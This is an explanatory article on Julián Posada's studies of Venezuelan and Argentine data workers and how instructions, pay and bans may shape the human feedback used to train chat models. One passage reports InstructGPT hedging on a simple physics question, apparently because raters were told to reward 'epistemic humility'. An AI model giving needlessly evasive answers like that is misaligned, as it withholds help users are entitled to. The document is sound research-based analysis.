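# Julián Posada's research on data workers and the human feedback used to align AI models

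## Posada's studies and the place of human judgement in training a model

Julián Posada is a Colombian sociologist and information scientist who teaches American studies at Yale University. He studies data work, his term for the human labour of collecting, labelling and checking data for machine learning. Most of the people he has interviewed did this work from home in Venezuela, for websites that split a client's order into small tasks. They drew outlines around cars in street photographs, sorted social media posts into hateful and harmless, and judged search engine results.

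Human judgement also goes into chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their makers train them partly on people's comparisons of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF is one of the main tools of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. So if instructions, pay and supervision shape what a data worker writes down, they may also shape what a chat model learns. This inference is tentative because Posada did his fieldwork between 2019 and 2021 and mostly looked at other kinds of data.

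### From streaming to data work

Posada grew up in Cali, where his father worked in a factory and belonged to a cooperative, and moved to France at 18 to study. He wrote his master's thesis about a streamer who showed the debates of the French National Assembly on Twitch, a site better known for video games. He then studied how delivery apps were changing the work of restaurant owners. Around 2018, universities, companies and international organisations began to publish ethical principles for AI, and Posada read them as a scholar of labour. In *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (2026), an interview for Tech Policy Press, he told Hendrix he was "very upset" to find that they rarely mentioned labour. When they did, they discussed the jobs that AI would change in the future. In one of his first publications, Posada replied that AI already depended on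 workers and that the discussion left out the people labelling its data.

Posada took this up in his doctorate at the University of Toronto. He had funding to travel in Latin America, but the Covid-19 pandemic forced him to do all his research online. *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work* draws on 38 interviews with platform workers to argue that weak regulation leaves them exposed to the market. A later essay, *Platform Authority and Data Quality* (2023), examines who decides what counts as a correct label. His book *Platform Extractivism*, which the University of California Press published in October 2026, combines interviews with 38 data workers with analyses of web traffic and annotation instructions. It argues that data platforms profit from economic crisis and inequality by drawing value from precarious workers.

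*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) is the most detailed account of the tasks themselves. Posada wrote it with Milagros Miceli, a researcher at the DAIR Institute and TU Berlin. It examines three platforms operating in Venezuela and one outsourcing company in Argentina, all under pseudonyms. A platform, in this sense, splits the work into tasks and supervises people mostly by algorithm, while an outsourcing company employs them under human managers. Clickrating recruited people to rate search results for a major technology company. Tasksource handled images for self-driving vehicles, and Workerhub handled content moderation and online retail. The most important client of Alamo, the Argentine company, was a large e-commerce corporation.

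Miceli and Posada collected 210 instruction documents, which tell workers which labels to use and how to apply them, and held 55 interviews. According to their text, 41 of these were with data workers, 6 with managers and 8 with requesters, the practitioners who order the data. (Their table of participants adds up to 43 workers, presumably because two people worked for two platforms and appear twice.) One of the two researchers observed Alamo's staff in Buenos Aires in May and June 2019. They carried out the Venezuelan part online from July 2020 to June 2021, signing up to the platforms and doing tasks themselves. They found their first interviewees through workers' groups on Facebook and Discord, and those people led them to others. The sample therefore leans towards workers who know other workers, a bias they acknowledge and tried to offset by comparing their results with similar studies.

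The French word in the title comes from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who used *dispositif* for a network of rules, habits, people and objects that together make some things seem self-evident. Prisons and the police are standard examples. Miceli and Posada's "data-production dispositif" is the set of instructions, working practices and tools that shapes both the data and the people who make it. A label on a picture therefore reflects how one person read the picture, as well as what that person was instructed to see, the options in the drop-down menu, and the penalty for a wrong answer.

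### How comparisons train a chat model

After its first training, on a very large body of text, a language model continues whatever text it receives. It does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous ones. Developers would like to train this behaviour directly, but nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes people's preferences as the proxy that developers use instead.

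Training usually begins with example answers. Annotators, the people who write or judge text for a language model, write good replies to a range of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Writing good replies is slow and judging them is far easier, so in the next stage the model produces two answers to the same prompt and the annotator picks the better one. Annotators often use a five-point scale, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used eight points, which rules out ties, but the developers reduced each judgement to A or B before training on it. Both answers may be wrong, in which case the annotator picks the less bad one.

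Even a large set of comparisons covers only a sliver of what users will ask, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It reads a prompt with an answer and gives out a single number. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model from statistics, connects these numbers to the annotators' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here P is the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, and r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives the two answers. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. If A scores one point more than B, the probability is about 73%, and at three points more it is about 95%.

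The reward model starts with poor scores, and training corrects them pair by pair. Suppose it scores A one point above B, but the annotator chose B. The model had given that choice a probability of only 27%, so training raises B's score and lowers A's. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle at the values that best predict the annotators' choices.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to both answers changes nothing, and a high score means that people would choose an answer over the others, whether or not it is true. The formula also has no variable for the annotator. If seven people in ten prefer A and three prefer B, the best fit is a gap of about 0.85 points in A's favour, regardless of who the three were or why they preferred B.

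In the last stage, the chat model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving the chat model too far from its starting point, because the reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data, and training for high scores will lead the chat model to produce such text. Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the chat model directly on the comparisons, using the same underlying formula.

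Developers collect new comparisons as a model changes, because comparisons work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one. Lambert describes a small contract, worth about half a million dollars, under which a supplier delivers weekly batches for six weeks and the buyer expects to discard much of the early data. Before collection starts, the buyer and supplier agree on long instructions that cover corner cases and priorities. RLHF therefore also involves requesters and instruction documents, both of which Miceli and Posada studied.

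As of 2026, human annotators share this work with machines. In AI feedback, a model that follows written principles compares the answers instead of a person. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the result, so developers can reward the chat model for a correct answer without human judgement. They can also turn these checks into comparisons in which a correct solution is preferred to a wrong one. Developers typically combine human feedback, AI feedback and automatic checks, but Lambert notes that the exact balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. People still write many of the prompts and work on the hardest tasks.

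In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on data labelling that Posada co-wrote, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) describe this change as a move from people producing labels to people checking a machine's labels. They warn that checkers tend to confirm a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more effort. If they are right, a person's approval of AI feedback is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

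### Four kinds of task, and their likeness to RLHF

Miceli and Posada sort the tasks they saw into four types, following a scheme by the sociologist Paola Tubaro and her colleagues. The resemblances to chat-model training described below are inferred from the form of the tasks.

Data generation means making new material. Workerhub asked people for photographs of themselves and their families, including children, along with each person's age and gender. At Alamo, workers photographed their own identity documents and then altered the pictures, changing a name, an address or a headshot, so that the client could train a system to spot forgeries.

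Data annotation, the most common type, means sorting material under labels that somebody else has chosen. Much of it involved images, such as marking which part was a road and which was a pedestrian, but Workerhub also gave its workers text. In a task titled "Identify Racism", they read social media posts and marked each one as racist, not racist or impossible to judge. This resembles the labelling behind the safety filters around chat models, which are classifiers that screen what a user asks or what the model is about to reply. These filters learn from examples that somebody has already labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. Social media posts differ from requests to a chatbot, but both kinds of labelling require a person to decide which category a text belongs in.

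The third type, algorithmic verification, in which a person judges a system's output, comes closest to RLHF. In one task, workers saw two lists of up to eight search suggestions each and chose the better list. The comparison formula applies unchanged if the search query is treated as the prompt and the two lists as answers A and B. Clickrating's tasks of this kind also had space for comments, as did Anthropic's early interface for comparing chat answers.

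Rating search suggestions is only partly like rating chat answers. An annotator can read eight suggestions in a few seconds, while a chat answer may run to a page of code or medical advice, and the annotator can misjudge it in many more ways. The ratings may also be used differently. Miceli and Posada describe workers assessing a search engine, sometimes against a competitor's, but do not establish that anyone trained a reward model on the results. A company can collect the same judgements just to measure how well its product is doing.

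AI impersonation was the rarest type, and the researchers found only one case. A major social media company had workers play the assistant in a conversation. They answered a user from a set list of facts and, if the list didn't cover the question, apologised and offered a related fact. This resembles the early stage of chat-model training, in which people write example answers for the assistant. But those examples are meant to teach the system to answer without the worker, while impersonation in Tubaro's scheme means that a worker stands in for a system that cannot finish the job.

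### The gap between the fieldwork and chat models

The Venezuelan fieldwork ended in June 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Miceli and Posada did not observe anyone comparing a chat model's answers, and their study does not document RLHF for such models. Most workers could not have supplied this information either. According to Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026), a broadcast interview with Posada about the book, most of them did not know whom they were working for or why.

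Posada connects these workers to generative AI, the systems that produce text and images. He published the book's opening pages as *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (2026). They follow a Venezuelan family who labelled images for two platforms, Hive and Remotasks. The 13-year-old son started on an old school computer, and his parents and sister joined in. Posada recalls that his first interviews coincided with the release of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and that ChatGPT and its rivals soon followed. He writes that the labour of families like this one made these developments possible "in part". This is plausible for the industry as a whole, since the platforms built up a workforce and a way of organising it that later buyers could use. But the family labelled roads, supermarket products and the insides of apartments, which is no evidence that their labels were used to train a chat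 model.

Scale AI provides a firmer connection. Posada, Quijano and Tubaro note in *How do platforms pay data workers?* that Remotasks is a subsidiary of Scale AI, and Lambert names Scale AI among the suppliers from which developers buy human data for chat models. The company has thus sold both kinds of work, though perhaps quite different people do each. Lambert writes that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, and he lists the effect of their workplace context on that data as an open question. Posada had been asking image labellers much the same question.

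More recently he has extended the term data work to almost everyone. "We all do data work when we interact with AI," he said in a May 2025 keynote for Data & Society (2025), a research institute in New York. The 2022 study reserved the term for outsourced labour, though it noted that internet users do some of this work when they solve picture puzzles to prove they are human. The wider claim is partly literal for chat models, because some applications show users two answers and ask which is better, or put a thumbs-up button under a reply. Whether a company trains on those clicks or only counts them varies by application. Users can also ignore the buttons without losing anything, unlike workers who depend on the tasks for their income.

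A web search found no remarks by Posada discussing RLHF by name, in his 2025 and 2026 interviews or elsewhere. The abbreviation does appear in the review he wrote with Munir and colleagues, as one of the keywords they used to search for papers.

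## Task instructions and who decides the right answer

Miceli and Posada found that requesters write their own worldview into the instruction documents. Workers then reproduce it in the data because they have little room to do anything else. That worldview is often American. In one task, "foreign language" meant any language other than English, so a Venezuelan who marked Spanish as foreign was correct. In another, every example of a "mail truck" belonged to the US Postal Service.

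### Whose categories the workers applied

This matters more when the labels sort people. For a facial recognition task, workers had to give each face one race from a list: White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian, or Ambiguous. They could choose "Ambiguous" only if they could not identify the person's race. The list made no sense to many of the Latin American workers. Miceli and Posada connect it to the groups that US law protects from discrimination, and suspect that the requester mainly wanted to limit its legal risk. A list drawn up that way leaves out caste and economic class, which matter a great deal in other countries.

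Gonzalo, who worked for Workerhub, had trouble with a task on hateful posts. He said the requester supplied plenty of examples, but the real posts were less clear-cut and he had to interpret the context himself. For instance, he said the requester would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently. A worker who disagreed with the requester would get the item wrong. Gonzalo's account is the only evidence about that sentence, and another document in the study defined hate speech to include negativity towards a group based on a "protected attribute", which seems to cover Latinos. Perhaps the two tasks had different rules, or perhaps the requester's checks did not match its own definition, but Gonzalo had no way to ask.

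Miceli and Posada came across another case themselves, in a task that asked workers to mark images as racist or not. One image showed crying cartoon figures in kippahs inside an oven while another cartoon character watched from outside. The researchers saw clear antisemitism, which they count as a form of racism, but the requester had instructed workers not to label such content as racist. The requester may have meant to put it in another category, such as religious hatred, but the task asked only a yes-or-no question, so workers could only record that the image was not racist.

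Other gaps are probably oversights. In a document for labelling street scenes, the requester first included pedestrians sitting on the ground, a bench or a ledge, and added a label for people lying down only in a later update. Miceli and Posada comment that the requester had overlooked people who sleep in the street, an omission that could be fatal if the data is used to train a self-driving car. The update shows that requesters can catch at least some of their own mistakes.

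Commercial aims also shaped the labels. A social media company had workers decide whether a post was "building awareness", which meant awareness of a brand or product, so personal and political posts did not qualify. Dean, a machine learning engineer at a German company that orders such data, told the researchers, "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines." He explained that the guidelines come from what the client's business needs.

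Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, had already described this pattern after fieldwork at annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia. They found that clients and managers impose the categories on annotators, whereas earlier research had mostly blamed biased labels on the annotators' personal views. The two studies are not independent, since Miceli worked on both and the Buenos Aires company may well be the one that later appears as Alamo.

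### The three parts of the dispositif

Instructions are one of the three parts of the data-production dispositif, along with working practices and tools. They contain definitions, examples and warnings. One requester wrote "We value your individual opinion" and, a few lines later, threatened to ban people who gave low-quality responses and withhold their pay.

Workers use the instruction documents differently depending on their situation. Platform workers fear bans, so they have reason to comply even when they disagree. Many of them read little English, and they write each other guides in Spanish to explain the tasks. At Alamo, the Argentine outsourcing company, managers held "criteria alignment" meetings, where the team went through a project until everyone thought about it the same way. Most workers there said that if unsure, they would follow the requester's reading, because the requester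 knew what the system was for. Cecilia, who worked for Tasksource, recalled being taught to think "like a machine and not like a human".

In the software, workers usually pick from a menu that holds only the requester's labels, and none of the three platforms let them change a label or suggest a new one. The researchers observed many projects at Alamo but saw workers help create the labels only once. Even then, the workers spent a long time discussing which Spanish words for vehicles the client would consider "neutral", meaning free of Argentine idiom.

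The concept is useful mainly because it explains why a better definition may change little. Even if the requester had rewritten its rule on hate speech, Gonzalo would still have had a fixed menu, no one to ask, and a score that fell whenever his answers differed from the expected ones.

### What the accuracy score measures

Posada told Democracy Now! that "the algorithm here is the manager." On all three platforms, the algorithm used the same three checks to score workers' accuracy.

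One check shows a worker the same item again after some time. If she first labels a flower red and later labels it pink, the algorithm treats her answer as spam. Because the check measures consistency, a worker can pass by repeating a mistake and fail by correcting one.

Another check uses items that already have a label. The algorithm counts any mismatch against the worker, even if the stored label is wrong. Gonzalo presumably meant this check.

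The algorithm also compares workers with their peers and treats the most common answer as correct. Miceli and Posada infer this from interviews and from earlier observations of Amazon Mechanical Turk, which they did not study themselves. Majority voting works well when people make independent mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. But these workers read each other's guides, partly to avoid losing points for straying from the majority. High agreement may therefore show only that many of them had read the same guide.

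All three checks catch people who click at random, a real problem for data buyers, but they also reward a worker for predicting the expected answer, whatever she thinks of the item. Munir and colleagues found similar behaviour in the research they reviewed. Workers who fear losing their pay suppress their own reading and guess what the requester wants, which Munir and colleagues call "performative alignment". Suppliers could apply the same checks to comparisons of chat answers, which would presumably create the same incentive. It is hard to tell how many do, since Lambert counts the collection of preference data among the most opaque parts of RLHF.

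### Five annotators who split three to two

In an invented example of how majority labels would affect a reward model, five annotators compare two answers to a question about a political protest. Three prefer answer A and two prefer answer B.

If the developer trains on all five votes, the best-fitting probability that a person prefers A is 3/5, or 0.6. Under the comparison formula, the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds:

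r_A − r_B = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

If the developer keeps only the majority label, the data omit the two dissenting votes and record only that A beat B. The training error for this item is −ln σ(r_A − r_B), which is 0.51 at a gap of 0.41, 0.31 at a gap of 1, and 0.05 at a gap of 3. Because a wider gap always lowers the error, this item pushes the scores apart until training stops or other examples pull them back.

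Keeping all five votes helps less than one might hope, because even when the reward model accurately records a three-to-two split, the chat model trained on its scores can favor the majority's answer almost every time. Let β be the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). A three-to-two split corresponds to a score gap of about 0.41, which multiplies the odds by about 58 if β is 0.1. A model that started out giving the two answers equally often would then give A about 98% of the time. Real training stops short of the ideal solution but shifts the odds in the same direction.

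If the two dissenters were careless, a majority vote is an improvement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers found that taking the majority label of three annotators raised agreement with their own choices from 72% to 77%. But this measures only how closely the labels match the requester's. If the dissenters belonged to the group that the text was about, the vote may have removed the best-informed answers. Munir and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing the make-up of a modelled jury altered 14% of decisions about toxic text.

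### What OpenAI told its annotators to value

The best-known instructions for rating a language model come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote and compared answers. OpenAI's researchers chose people whose judgements resembled their own, using a rough threshold of 75% agreement on comparisons and on flagging sensitive text. Hiring therefore shaped the data to reflect the requester's view before the contractors had labelled anything for training.

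The instructions changed during the project. While the contractors produced training data, they had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The researchers explained that doing so in training would have required difficult decisions, for instance about when the model should refuse a request. Given the same two answers, a contractor could therefore be right to prefer one during training and the other during evaluation.

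The evaluation document also explained how to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness against each other. Contractors could rate a slightly less truthful or harmless answer higher if it was much more helpful, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. The researchers also warned against American defaults, such as assuming that "football" means American football or that "the president" is the US president. Requesters can therefore use instructions to correct a narrow view as well as to impose one, as in the mail truck example.

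The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, despite the screening, the detailed instructions and a shared chat room for questions. A separate group, who had not been screened and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Because of cost, the researchers assigned most comparisons to a single annotator, so they usually could not see which items were contested.

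OpenAI's researchers also divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the group they had not seen 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. The researchers took this as evidence that the models had learned more than the quirks of particular people. The same result would be expected if all the contractors were following the same instructions, and the figures don't show which explanation is right. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI's researchers had called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same workforce that trained it, because success would show that the model satisfied those people's ratings, which may not capture what the developers care about. In that project, they had explained the task to Scale AI's workers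 through written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had made themselves.

The InstructGPT researchers acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the contractors' preferences, which were influenced by the instructions, by who had given them, and by the fact that this was a paid job. They added that they were therefore also aligning it to their own preferences. Miceli and Posada reached much the same view from the workers' side that year.

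It is harder to show that a particular instruction changed a model's behaviour. OpenAI's most suggestive example is InstructGPT's hedging. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there were too many factors to predict the result accurately. The researchers suspected that this was partly because they had told contractors to reward "epistemic humility", which led the contractors to prefer cautious answers and the reward model to learn that preference. The explanation is plausible, but they reported no comparison with a model trained without that instruction. A controlled test would randomly assign annotators to different instructions, show them the same answers, and train a separate model on each group's choices. OpenAI's researchers called for more study of how instructions and interfaces affect the data and the model.

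Later instructions are harder to examine. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. His example of an instruction document is still the one for InstructGPT.

### Written principles as instructions

AI feedback replaces the annotator with a model, but someone still has to write the instructions. A developer who tells a model to prefer the less harmful answer has to decide what counts as harm and how much helpfulness to give up to avoid it, just as OpenAI did for its contractors. In that sense, the requester keeps the same power but exercises it through written principles instead of annotator instructions.

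Written principles can also make the choice of right answers easier to criticise. Anthropic, for example, has published the "constitution" it uses in training Claude, so outsiders can read the rules and object to them. Gonzalo had to guess his requester's rules from examples and from the answers marked wrong. Principles for a model are also quick and cheap to test. A critic could change one sentence, have a model judge the same thousand pairs again, and count how many judgments change. Doing that with human annotators would take weeks and require a budget.

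Munir and colleagues are more pessimistic. In the studies they reviewed, automated judges tended to favour the perspective of managers and decision-makers over that of the people harmed. Small changes in the format of the prompt also swung the results of automated moderation. A company could therefore replace a large workforce with a few lines of instruction without being accountable to anyone for how its decisions change. If Munir and colleagues are right about that sensitivity, publishing the principles is not enough, because the verdict also depends on the exact prompt and the model used.

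General principles also leave out many important details. OpenAI wanted InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but that list doesn't show that helpfulness came first in training. Difficult comparisons were decided by the order of the values and the exceptions.

Researchers also lose a source of information when a model replaces human annotators. Miceli and Posada could learn about the rules on hate speech and racism because the people applying them were willing to talk. Human annotators can notice that a rule is strange and tell an outsider. Published principles are still better than secret instructions, but to make up for this loss they would need to come with the full prompts and many decided cases.

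### Consistent labels and a way to question them

Developers have good reasons to want annotators to follow one standard. If some annotators reward short answers and others reward long ones, the reward model learns a compromise that suits neither group. Eva, who managed a data company in Bulgaria, told Miceli and Posada that labelling problems come less from laziness than from people understanding the requirements differently. Some instructions also prevent real errors. Tasksource's trainers told Cecilia that if she labelled a police car as an ordinary car, a self-driving vehicle might learn to treat it as one. Under OpenAI's evaluation document, the answer to a question that wrongly assumes a politician went to prison should correct the assumption, not just call the matter unclear. Annotators relying on their own taste might well prefer the vaguer, more tactful answer.

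A published standard may also be fairer than the taste of whichever worker gets the task, since users can argue with a rule. Miceli and Posada acknowledge that instructions help workers complete their tasks, but they say too little about the value of consistency. They are more persuasive on who gets to object. Workerhub could have applied one rule on hate speech to everyone and still asked its Latin American workers whether the rule made sense.

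Miceli and Posada propose that requesters explain what the data is for, with examples of how the finished system will use it. They also say workers should be able to question the labels, and platforms should open a channel for their feedback. In their summary of the study, they report that companies which accepted feedback could find and correct errors more quickly. The requesters they interviewed also said that outsourcing companies delivered better data than platforms, though at a higher price, and gave direct communication with managers as one reason. This evidence is testimony from eight people, and the researchers did not measure label quality.

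Clickrating, their model for a feedback channel, is only a partial precedent. Workers' comments there could be substantial, but they concerned the search results under review. Like the other platforms, Clickrating did not let workers suggest changes to the labels, and it timed their work. OpenAI's chat room for InstructGPT is a closer precedent, because contractors could ask the people who had written the instructions about difficult cases. This was practical partly because there were only about 40 contractors.

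Explaining a task's purpose to workers could backfire. Alamo's workers deferred to requesters because requesters knew what the system was for, so workers who know more about the product may just get better at guessing the answer requesters want. Requesters who explain a task would also need to let workers disagree with them.

Discussion seems to resolve a lot of disagreement. In the 2020 summarisation study, OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had talked over. Some of that gain may come from correcting errors, and some from one person giving way to another. Munir and colleagues suggest that annotators should help to write the guidelines and keep a log of their judgement calls and the reasons for them. If annotators split three to two over a chat answer, the log could show whether the two in the minority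 had misread the question or had understood the rule and thought it was wrong.

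## Pay, bans and dependence, and what they may do to feedback

A log of disagreements is useful only if annotators feel safe writing in it. The Venezuelan data workers Posada interviewed had good reason to feel unsafe, because many needed their platform earnings for food and medicine, and a platform could close their accounts without explanation.

### María and Rogelio's family

The family who labelled images for Hive and Remotasks had already emigrated once, to Bogotá. María, an administrative technician, worked there in a nail salon, and Rogelio, a computer science teacher, became a street vendor. Both lost their income when the pandemic began, and they risked losing their home in Venezuela to expropriation, so they went back. After crossing the border, they spent several days in a government reception centre.

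A friend told them about the platforms. Setting up accounts took so much effort that the parents looked for other work first. Their son started without them and eventually earned 18 cents. Rogelio then made just over $2 on his first day and transferred it to PayPal to check that the money was real. In December 2020, the family earned $20 in one day, their highest daily total, by labelling objects in footage of apartments for a Hive task called "Beast Mode".

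Early in 2021, Beast Mode disappeared, Remotasks ended its hourly wage, and the remaining tasks paid far less. By the time Posada interviewed the family that summer, their Hive earnings no longer reached $5 a week, the platform's minimum payout. They told him they were grateful for the income but could not go on like this.

### Earnings, thresholds and bans

The platform workers in Miceli and Posada's study earned $15 to $60 a week, with an average of about $20. The researchers put the Venezuelan minimum wage at around $1 a month in March 2021, so an average week on a platform paid about as much as 20 months at the minimum wage. This comparison makes platform pay look better than it was, because nobody could live on the minimum wage. Enrique, a Workerhub worker who lived with his spouse, mother and aunt, estimated that food alone cost about $50 a week.

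Hourly figures are rougher. In MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), a Scale AI executive said Venezuelans on Remotasks earned an average of a little more than 90 cents an hour. One of the magazine's reporters tried the platform from Venezuela and made 11 cents in two hours, including the tutorial. Democracy Now! introduced its interview with Posada by giving 50 cents an hour as the low end of pay. Alamo, the Argentine outsourcing company, paid the equivalent of $1.70 an hour in 2019, the legal minimum there. Its workers also had a regular salary and permanent jobs, which they had organised to demand.

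Platform workers could not withdraw their money until their balance reached a minimum of $5 to $12. If they fell short, they had to wait another week, and if the platform banned them before they could withdraw it, they lost the money. Miceli and Posada call this "institutionalized wage theft". Juan, who worked for Workerhub, lost his account and his balance although his accuracy score was high. He could have asked why on the platform's Discord channel, but he said that people who asked questions there got banned. He opened another account with the same email address and worked for a week before Workerhub closed that one too, again without paying him.

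"There are huge power imbalances," Posada told MIT Technology Review. "Platforms decide how things are done." Olivia, a worker who had diabetes and paid for her own insulin, told the researchers she could not risk losing Tasksource because it was her only income.

### From a platform balance to bolivars

Even workers in good standing had to convert their balance into something shops would accept. In *Deeply Embedded Wages*, Posada (2024) examined how workers did this, drawing on 38 interviews from 2021 and four follow-ups in November 2022. The "embeddedness" of the title refers to workers' dependence on a network of companies and individuals, each with its own rules and charges.

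Clickrating and Workerhub paid through PayPal. Tasksource used AirTM, a Mexican payment service whose internal currency, AirUSD, cannot leave the service. To get the money out, a worker had to find another user who would take the AirUSD and send the same value in another form. Many workers then moved their pay into an electronic wallet such as Binance, which charged less for everyday transfers. Finally, they sold their digital money to a local broker, since many shops took only bolivars. They found trustworthy brokers through private Telegram and WhatsApp groups. The administrators of at least one group charged a small fee and checked members' identities.

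In June 2021, PayPal's fee for Venezuelans started at 0.89% and passed 5% on a transfer of $100, while AirTM charged 1.25%. AirTM would have taken 25 cents from an average week's earnings of $20. The published commissions alone look modest, but Posada gives no figure for the brokers' share, so the total loss is unclear.

The risk of exclusion seems more serious. Each service could freeze an account if its owner lacked the right documents. Andrés had no passport, so he received his Workerhub pay through his cousin's wallet. Others took risks by investing. Eduardo put $50, half a month's earnings, into cryptocurrencies and saw it double before the price fell. But the services also gave workers a way to save. The bolivar could lose value within hours, and for people without foreign bank accounts, digital dollars were one of the few alternatives to hiding banknotes.

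### Remotasks Plus in the platform's own records

Workers' accounts of missing pay are usually hard for outsiders to check, but Posada and colleagues could do so because Remotasks gave them its records for Remotasks Plus Venezuela. This scheme had paid the hourly wage that María and Rogelio's family lost. It ran from March 2020 to April 2021 and offered training, minimum hourly pay and bonuses. The records cover hours, quality, bonuses and payments for every Venezuelan participant, including people who would never have joined a workers' group or answered a call for interviews.

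The scheme attracted a steadily growing workforce through 2020, and many people turned what had been a side job into their main source of income. Over time, a few of them came to do most of the work. The researchers also found that Remotasks had unclear criteria for bonuses, penalties and extra hours, and that it capped the hours it would pay for. Participation fell in 2021, partly because conditions had worsened, and then Scale AI shut the scheme down.

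Workers told MIT Technology Review about undercounted hours, a limit of 60 paid hours a week and final payments that never came. Scale AI replied that its records showed "no outstanding payments" from the programme. Posada and his colleagues confirm the limit and the unclear rules, but their summary doesn't estimate how much money, if any, Remotasks withheld.

### Why workers valued the platforms

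Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan engineer living in Colombia, worked for the platform Appen while managing diabetes. Appen once suspended her for "dishonest answers", admitted this was an administrative error, but took months to restore her account. She still told MIT Technology Review, "I've survived because of this platform." A Tasksource worker who had done farm work in Colombia, sometimes for 14 hours a day, was glad to be at home and set his own pace. At Alamo, several people whose families had done informal cleaning and construction work for generations were proud to have a desk job.

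For *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean*, Williams, De Los Santos and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 workers on the platform Toloka, 36 of them Venezuelan. 73% of all respondents agreed that the work had helped them towards financial independence, and most said that their families respected it. But the researchers recruited through Toloka, so workers it had banned presumably could not answer. Nine in ten respondents worked there only once or twice a week and most appeared to be middle class, so they probably had less to lose than Olivia.

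Appen told MIT Technology Review that it paid above the minimum wage and closed accounts because of fraud, for example when workers disguised their location to get tasks meant for richer countries. Such fraud is a real problem for data buyers, though workers replied that the platforms' unrealistic demands pushed them into it.

All of this is consistent with the claim that workers were dependent. A worker who is grateful for her only income has more reason to protect it, and perhaps to keep quiet when a task makes no sense.

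### Does dependence change the labels?

In *Deeply Embedded Wages*, Posada argues that insecure work is associated with lower data quality, which affects the models trained on the data. The proposed mechanism is that a worker who needs to keep her account avoids risk, so she gives the answer the platform expects, works fast and doesn't report faults.

Even a small risk of a ban could outweigh what a task pays. As an invented example, suppose a worker earns $20 a week, has $5 waiting in her account and would need four weeks to replace the income. A ban would cost her $85. If giving her own reading of one item raises the chance of a ban by one in a thousand, the expected cost is 8.5 cents, and the task may pay only one cent.

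The interviews support this part of the chain fairly well. Rodolfo, who worked for Tasksource, said the platform could expel people who had followed the instructions thoroughly. Carolina, at Clickrating, took whatever paid best among the few tasks open to her. But the threat of a ban also gives workers a reason to be careful, which might even improve the labels when an item has a clear answer, such as whether a street has a traffic light. The harm is more likely where reasonable people disagree, as OpenAI's contractors did on more than a quarter of their comparisons.

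There is also good evidence that some workers don't report problems with tasks. Fuentes showed reporters an assessment in which the videos would not play, but after her experience with Appen's customer service, she didn't think reporting it was worth the trouble. Yolima, at Tasksource, said workers warned each other on Facebook and WhatsApp about tasks that marked correct answers as wrong. The warnings helped her colleagues but did not reach the requester. Ricardo Huggines said Remotasks Plus removed him for complaining too much about pay and workload. Scale AI said it investigated complaints and might revoke access for poor performance, fraud or spam. One Toloka worker surveyed by Williams and colleagues had sent requesters suggestions and never got a reply.

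The evidence that silence leads to worse data is weaker. The requesters who told Miceli and Posada that outsourcing companies deliver better data also said that the same team usually stays on a project throughout. These companies also differ from platforms in pay, contracts, training and management, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of insecurity. One such company, Alamo, deliberately hired people from poor neighbourhoods, and a manager said it preferred to turn away applicants who might find a job elsewhere. If workers at outsourcing companies also have few alternatives, the better data may come from steady teams and managers who answer questions.

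Obedience also raises quality as requesters measured it, which was usually by how well the work matched their instructions. In his 2024 article, Posada writes that the 2022 study established "a direct link" between insecurity and data quality, but that claim is stronger than the study's interviews can support. Neither work measures the effect on a trained model.

The Remotasks records could provide a better test, since they contain both pay and quality for the same people over 13 months. In their conference abstract, Posada and his colleagues ask whether bonuses and penalties coincided with drops in quality, but they do not report an answer there.

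### What hurried ratings would do to a reward model

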